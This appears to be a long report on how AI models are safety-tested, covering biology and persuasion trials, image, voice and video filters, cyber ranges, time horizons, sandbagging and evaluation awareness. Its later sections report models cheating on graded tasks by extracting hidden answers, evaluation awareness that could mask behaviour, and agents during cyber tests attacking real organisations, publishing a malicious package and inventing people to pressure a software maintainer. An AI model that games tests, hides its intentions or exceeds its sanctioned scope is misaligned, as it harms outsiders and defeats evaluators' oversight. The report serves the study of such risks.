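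Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Completion rates were also higher for people with models at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

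Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and more practice with the models.

Participants also used old models, mostly from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them only in the fifth week. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result is therefore poor evidence about the models that developers are now deciding whether to release.

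### Trials of persuasion

Trials of persuasion have less need for a harmless substitute, because researchers can safely change people's minds on an ordinary political question and measure the change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software assigned the partners at random, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

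The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to select the most persuasive, and they recruited competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

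| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The margin of error on each of these leads is about 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by a point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

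When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the average number of checkable factual claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, both human and AI, making more claims was associated with more persuasion. This association was about equally strong for accurate and inaccurate claims, and participants were bad at telling them apart. The volume of information probably explains the AI's advantage, although the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own.

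In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single chat seems to have a small lasting effect, but many people talk to an AI every day, and these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

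The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, a format that favors fast writers. The canvassers might do better in person. The AI also used a limited set of methods because the researchers told it to rely on facts, which earlier work had found effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether tailoring messages to a person's psychology makes them more persuasive. If tailoring does, the trial may have underestimated what a campaign with personal data could achieve.

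### When the methods disagree

Question sets, trials and red teams have suggested very different levels of biological risk. The UK AI Security Institute has private sets of open-ended questions on which people with PhDs score roughly 40 to 50 per cent. By late 2025 the best models exceeded the experts' score by up to 60 per cent in biology, and by almost 90 per cent on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Yet the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, who used models from the same year, mostly failed, which a reader of the test scores alone would not have expected.

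Studies of written work fall in between. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems. Those with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

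These findings are compatible, because a person can write a good plan and still contaminate the cells. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how the work is done. Models also often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes.

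Some of the gap may come from how people use the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed beginners working with a model's help, so the beginners were not using the model as well as they could. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. If poor use is the main obstacle, uplift could grow as people gain practice, even without better models.

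The evidence is mixed on whether heavier use of a model helps people succeed. The institute reports that beginners in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model, but it gives no figures, and keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

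A developer has to combine a red team's result with this evidence. If experts can defeat a model's biological safeguards in seven hours, the developer should assume that a capable attacker will get whatever help the model can give. How much that matters depends on the uplift the help provides. A trial that ruled out a large uplift would be a good reason to treat the broken safeguard as less urgent, but the laboratory trial didn't rule out a doubling, and the models it tested are out of date. A developer would be wrong to cite that trial as proof that the high question scores are harmless.

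The institute uses trials to work out which automated scores should cause concern, then watches for those scores with cheaper tests. This is sensible because a trial can rarely finish in time for a release. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, when developers had already released newer models. But the link between scores and uplift may change as models improve and people get better at using them, and a developer whose capability threshold is based on uplift has to estimate that change without a current trial.

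## Testing images, audio and video

Most of the tests described so far grade text. Images, audio and video need other tests, partly because harmless parts can combine into something harmful. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The caption "these smell bad" is fine under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. Similarly, someone could add invented audio about an invasion to a real video of routine military exercises. A filter that checks each part separately could miss the harm in both cases.

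Images, audio and video are also harder to grade than text. Software can search a written answer in a moment, but a person may have to watch a whole video to grade it, and two people can disagree about whether it is degrading.

A fake image or recording can also harm the person whose face or voice it imitates, even if the same words would be harmless in another voice. Products that edit pictures make this easier because a user can start from a photograph of a real person, such as a classmate. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) lists transforming one image into another among the new risks of GPT-4o's built-in image generator.

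### An image audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an image generator under-represents women among surgeons. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. The auditor fixes four prompts, such as "a surgeon at work", none of which mentions gender. They record the model version and settings, and whether the product rewrites prompts before they reach the generator.
2. They generate 100 images per prompt, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and keep all 400.
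3. Two raters separately label the person in each image as apparently a man or apparently a woman. A third label, "unclear", is available, but here neither rater needs it.
4. The auditor checks how far the raters agree. They give the same label to 92 per cent of the images, and each labels 70 per cent as men. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the time. Agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.92 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.81, where 1 is perfect.
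5. After the raters settle their disagreements, 30 per cent of the images show women, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 25.5 to 34.5 per cent.
6. The auditor compares this share with a reference population, which they should have named before seeing the results.

The last step can reverse the verdict:

| Reference population | Women in it | Verdict on a generator that shows 30% |
|---|---|---|
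| Surgeons now working in the country | 20% | It shows women too often |
| Surgeons in training there | 40% | It shows women too rarely |
| All adults | 50% | It shows women far too rarely |

The images are the same in every row. A publisher illustrating a report on today's workforce might reasonably choose the first population, and a careers service for schools might choose the third. A statistical test can't show which population is the right one to use. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever population gives the verdict they want.

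Some prompts have no obvious reference population. Rauh and colleagues mention images that showed only Christian churches in response to the prompt "a house of worship". An auditor could compare these images with the religious buildings in the user's country or with the faiths of the world's population.

Results for individual prompts can also differ widely from the average. If the four prompts produced 5, 10, 45 and 60 per cent women, the overall share would still be 30 per cent, so the auditor should report each prompt's result separately. The interval also applies only to these four prompts, and generating more images from them would not show how the model responds to a fifth.

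Software can label the images more cheaply than people, but its biases affect the result. If a captioning system tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, an audit based on its captions will measure the captioner's bias as well as the generator's. As with software that grades text, the auditor should check a sample of the software's labels against labels made by people.

### The review of more than 200 safety evaluations

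Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind found 95 evaluations of unfair representation or toxic content, and 23 per cent of these measured bias by linking two genders with occupations. Such tests are common partly because researchers reused two sets of questions that others had written for a narrower purpose, to test whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Far fewer tests covered age, disability, religion or nationality.

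The 95 came from a review of more than 200 safety evaluations. The researchers searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' system cards, followed citations, and invited submissions. They included English-language work published between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that reported results from a generative system. They classified each evaluation by the type of content it tested, the risk it addressed and how much of the surrounding context it considered.

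They found three gaps:

- **Modality.** The vast majority of the evaluations looked only at text. Four tested audio outputs and none tested video.
- **Risk coverage.** There were few tests for malicious use, for harm to people's autonomy, or for social, economic and environmental harm.
- **Context.** Most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation. Few studied how people interact with a system or how it affects society.

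The count of zero for video excludes tests that researchers built for ordinary video but never applied to a generative system. It also excludes any testing companies did in private.

The modality gap has narrowed since then, at least at OpenAI, whose system cards now report tests of voice, video and images, some with thousands of prompts. But one company's cards can't show how far the whole field has moved, and outsiders can't easily rerun tests that OpenAI built from its own red teaming and its users' recordings. The context gap looks harder to close, since most figures in these cards still describe single outputs.

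### Voice

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes an early detailed voice test. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of the model. OpenAI also converted existing text tests into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and usually graded only the words of the reply.

Testing with synthetic speech was an easy way to check whether refusals carried over from text to audio. They did, with the model avoiding unsafe answers 99 per cent of the time in text and about 100 per cent in audio. But synthetic speech lacks the background noise, interruptions and changes of tone in a real conversation. A transcript of the reply also doesn't capture sarcasm or show whose voice the model used.

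In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice changes.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). These rates depend on what share of the test clips contained a wrong voice. If wrong voices are much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, most alarms could be false.

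OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o would identify people by their voices. The model should refuse to name a stranger from a recording, but it may name Abraham Lincoln if someone reads out a famous line of his. Extra training raised correct refusals from 83 to 98 per cent. It also raised correct answers to permitted requests from 70 to 83 per cent, so the final model still refused about one in six of them.

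Another test compared how GPT-4o performed with 27 English voices from many countries and with OpenAI's preset voices. It did slightly worse with the 27 voices on four question sets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test measures how well the model understands different accents, but not whether it speaks some accents better than others, a problem for which Rauh and colleagues had found no test.

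OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models released in July 2026 that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested them on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and separately on synthetic speech created to test difficult cases. The table compares the main model, GPT-Live-1, with its predecessor. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real users' prompts, old → new | Synthetic prompts, old → new |
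|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |

The new model appeared to improve greatly on emotional reliance in the synthetic test, but it may be worse on real prompts, although that drop was not statistically significant. A company that ran only the synthetic test would have missed this possible decline. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users persistently steer the model towards unsafe answers.

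The gains probably also overstate the improvement in safety. OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that its older voice models had handled badly. A new model that was no safer overall could still score higher, because many of its failures would occur in cases the test left out. Since the test favors the new model in this way, its lower score on emotional reliance is more worrying.

OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings for this test, and it is unclear whether the speaker's tone reached the model. If it didn't, the test used the users' actual words but did not fully test voice.

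The 2026 card has no figures for imitation or speaker identification, so readers can't compare GPT-Live with GPT-4o on either. Red teamers tried both with the product's outer safeguards switched off, and they also tried voices that sounded like children's. OpenAI reports that the model followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. The product uses a fixed set of voices, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate, later card for GPT-Live-1.1.

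### Likeness in video and images

When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo, and it refused to generate public figures from text prompts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested the filters behind these rules. Red teamers collected thousands of adversarial prompts, and OpenAI ran them through a version of the model that did not refuse. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos the filters caught and how many harmless ones they let through.

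The filters caught 98.4 per cent of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and about 96 per cent of those that didn't. The catch rate was lowest for violence and gore (95.1 per cent) and highest for self-harm (99.7 per cent). The filters also wrongly blocked the largest share of harmless videos in the self-harm category (5.4 per cent).

At a 98.4 per cent success rate, 16 of every 1,000 sexual videos that use someone's likeness still get through. The card has no figures for non-sexual impersonation, or for how often someone could get the cameo feature to accept another person's face. OpenAI withdrew the product on 26 April 2026, according to its *Creating with Sora safely*.

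OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of the whole image system, which has separate filters for the request, any picture the user supplies, and the finished image. When OpenAI entered prompts designed to break its rules, the system displayed an unsafe image for 1.09 per cent of them with the Sunburst model and 1.41 per cent with Flare. The rate for the previous version, Images 2.0, was 1.64 per cent. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

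These rates look better than Sora's partly because they use a different denominator. Sunburst produced a safe image for about 77 per cent of the prompts. The other 23 per cent ended in either a block or an unsafe image, and the filters missed about 1 in 21 of these, or nearly 5 per cent. The comparison with Sora is still rough, because the prompts were different and the system may have blocked some before generating anything.

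Some test categories were small. Sunburst displayed unsafe images for none of the extremism prompts, compared with 2.56 per cent for the older Images 2.0, but those percentages could come from a test of as few as 39 prompts. In a test that size, Images 2.0 would have failed once and Sunburst never, and Sunburst's true failure rate could still be above 7 per cent.

OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk of Images 2.5, but it doesn't report a separate failure rate for them. It counts them in an "other" category with religious figures, satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. Sunburst's failure rate for that category was 1.64 per cent.

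Images can also contain dangerous text. To test for this, OpenAI gave each model question sets on biology and hacking and told it to draw its reasoning and answer inside a picture. OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high risk in either subject, but it still applied its stronger biological safeguards.

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can make animated images and keep reference pictures for later use, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). It has its own system card. The results for Images 2.5 shouldn't be applied to it, because the earlier test did not cover the risk of users animating a stored photograph of a real person.

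### Provenance marking

Developers also mark generated files so that people can identify them. Images 2.5 adds C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin in an industry-standard format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Sora videos also carried C2PA metadata, and downloaded videos had a visible moving watermark.

To test a mark, an evaluator would crop, compress and screenshot marked files, then count how many the detector still recognised. Metadata is especially easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it. The evaluator would also run the detector on genuine photographs to count false alarms. Neither the Sora 2 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports results from such tests.

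Even a mark that survives has limited value as a safeguard. It can help a journalist identify a fake video of a politician, but a fake sexual image can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows a model made it. A missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine, because other generators may not add one.

### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

Evaluators usually prove that a safeguard has failed by producing the output it should have stopped. Doing this with child sexual abuse imagery would create illegal material. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), the risk of criminal liability in the UK kept developers from running such tests.

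Developers can test some of the surrounding safeguards instead. They can check whether a filter rejects a written request while the generator is disconnected, or inspect the training data for illegal images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and uses a classifier from the organisation Thorn to look for new ones in uploads. These methods measure how well a company recognises the material, but not how easily its own generator could produce it. A model trained on clean data may still be able to produce it by combining things it learned separately.

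In November 2025 the UK government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to create a legal defence for testing AI models. The amendments, described in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), covered child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. They would allow "authorised testers", who could include technology companies and child-protection charities, to examine models before release. DIGIT reported at the time that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online, had removed 426 pieces of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier.

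The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, it lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess generators of abuse images for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. The Act's provisions start on different dates set by the government (Dave, 2026, *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*). A developer that wants to rely on the new defence therefore has to check that the defence is in force and that the government's permission covers both the developer and the planned test.

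## Testing agents for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour

The tests described so far examine what a model writes, says or draws. An agent can also run programs, edit files, search the web and correct its own mistakes, sometimes for hours without help. If it writes a faulty attack program, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. A test with one question and one graded answer would miss this.

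Evaluators run a capability test to find out what an agent can do. They might switch off its refusals, give it plenty of time and tell it to break into a simulated company network. Even one success in ten attempts could be worrying.

Evaluators run propensity tests to find out what an agent tends to do. They set a task that requires no harm and count how often the agent causes some anyway. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might break into another system because that is the quickest way to finish. The count depends heavily on the situation the evaluators invent, which makes it harder to generalise from. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations covers capability and safeguards but leaves propensity to future work.

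### The parts of an agent test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

AISI's earlier tests were narrower, and most were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring a real attacker would face. They were also becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025, but that this Anthropic model succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time in April 2026.

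An agent works through tools, such as a command line, and a harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. The harness is one of the main reasons chatbot-style tests fall short, because the same model can finish a long task in one harness but not in another. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed the record of earlier work and kept the relevant details. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of interactive puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one. OpenAI recommends using a shared harness, or a fixed set of them, to compare models, and the strongest credible harness to find out what a model can do.

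Evaluators also have to limit how many tokens an agent can use per attempt. When AISI raised the limit on The Last Ones from 10 million to 100 million, the most it allowed, performance improved by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the results are a lower bound on what the agents can do. The cost of each success can be more informative than the success rate. If an attempt costs $100 and one in ten succeeds, an attacker pays about $1,000 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

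Software can usually check whether the agent succeeded, because the agent has to obtain something that it could reach only by completing the attack. Evaluators can also count how many steps it finished. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Few organisations can afford to measure human baselines by paying several experts to spend days on every long task.

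Finally, evaluators review the transcripts, which record everything the agent did. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. But it had got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI couldn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples whenever they run a test, and look for refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and shortcuts.

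### Results on the simulated networks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder range.

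| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
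| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10, so the newer checkpoint's lead on The Last Ones could be due to chance. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore underestimate the released model's abilities.

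The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent started with network access. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models developed new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

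These results also have limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and disabled one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection, but nobody responded to alerts. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details.

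Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

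Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a clearer limit, in tests of attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". This result doesn't contradict AISI's, because the targets and methods differ. Together, the two findings suggest that a model that solves one hardened network every time may still fail against other well-protected targets.

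### Time horizons and cheating

A cyber range tests one kind of attack. To track agents' general ability, some evaluators estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, where length is how long the task takes people.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Task length is measured by how long people take. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If a model completes 70 per cent of two-hour tasks and 30 per cent of ten-hour tasks, the halfway point on a logarithmic time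 scale is the square root of 2 × 10, or about four and a half hours. That is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and it fails half of them.

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it tried to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

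| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting its cheating attempts as failures could underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

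METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would overestimate how much the test contributed to that conclusion.

Other models have cheated too. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the transcripts and removed the successes that came from shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

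The tasks are also becoming too easy for models. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking at an 80 per cent success rate, and in February 2026 it found that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

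METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week. These models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

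This supports part of the criticism in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that an AI can complete in real work, which is messier than work a computer can grade. A time horizon is useful for comparing models and following a trend, but on its own it is weak evidence that a model can or can't carry out a particular dangerous project.

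### Elicitation and sandbagging

The accuracy of a capability test depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts and tools, larger budgets or further training. Too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is but, as with red teaming, effort beyond any realistic attacker's means can exaggerate the threat.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities and behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research, and those runs give little information about how the models would have behaved if they had agreed.

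Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model might sandbag if it expected a high score to delay its release or lead to retraining. Because the underperformance is deliberate, it may persist however carefully evaluators write their prompts, unlike underperformance caused by poor elicitation.

Evaluators can look for an ability that a model did not show in testing by briefly training the model on correct solutions. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably had the ability already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult new skill. This method requires correct solutions and permission to alter the model, and outside evaluators often have neither.

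Evaluators can also give the model a reason to underperform and see whether it does. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, did this with GPT-5.5. In its test, the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. It still scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on a related task, so there was little sign of sandbagging. The result is less reassuring because Apollo also found signs in the transcripts that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it follows its developer's intentions. OpenAI reports that these signs were moderate or stronger in 52 per cent of the samples from this test and in none of the comparison samples.

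### Evaluation awareness

Apollo's figure of 52 per cent is one of the latest published measurements of evaluation awareness. It applies to one model in one unusual test, and the scenario itself may have made the model more likely to identify it as a test. The figure also relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss cases in which the model recognised the test without writing that down. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment but gave no rate.

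The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, so a propensity test makes it look safer than it is. But a model that believes a network is simulated may attack it more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, and the test could then overestimate how often the model would knowingly cause real harm. An evaluator who finds evaluation awareness therefore can't correct for it simply by raising the measured failure rate.

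Evaluators have several responses, none of which fully solves the problem:

- They can make tests more realistic, for example by recreating tasks from real use. This is difficult, because agents notice small clues. AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, according to AISI.
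- They can stop a run partway, change the clues about whether the situation is real, and let the model continue from there. If its behaviour changes, awareness probably affected the original result.
- Developers can train a model to remark on tests less often, but it might learn only to keep its suspicions to itself. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since this would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.
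- Researchers with white-box access can look inside the model for signs of recognition that it doesn't put into words.

METR takes GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI could also catch worse problems. But it warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

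### When the test does the harm

An agent can harm outsiders during a test if it can reach them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an error in the test environments had left them connected. One outside partner had built all of the environments.

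In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but inferred that it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it recognised its mistake, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

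Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation from July, when it had described the cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. This also weakens any measurement of evaluation awareness that relies on written reasoning, because a model's statement that it is in a test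 may partly be an excuse.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore included an unsanctioned action, but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

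In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any harm resulted, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

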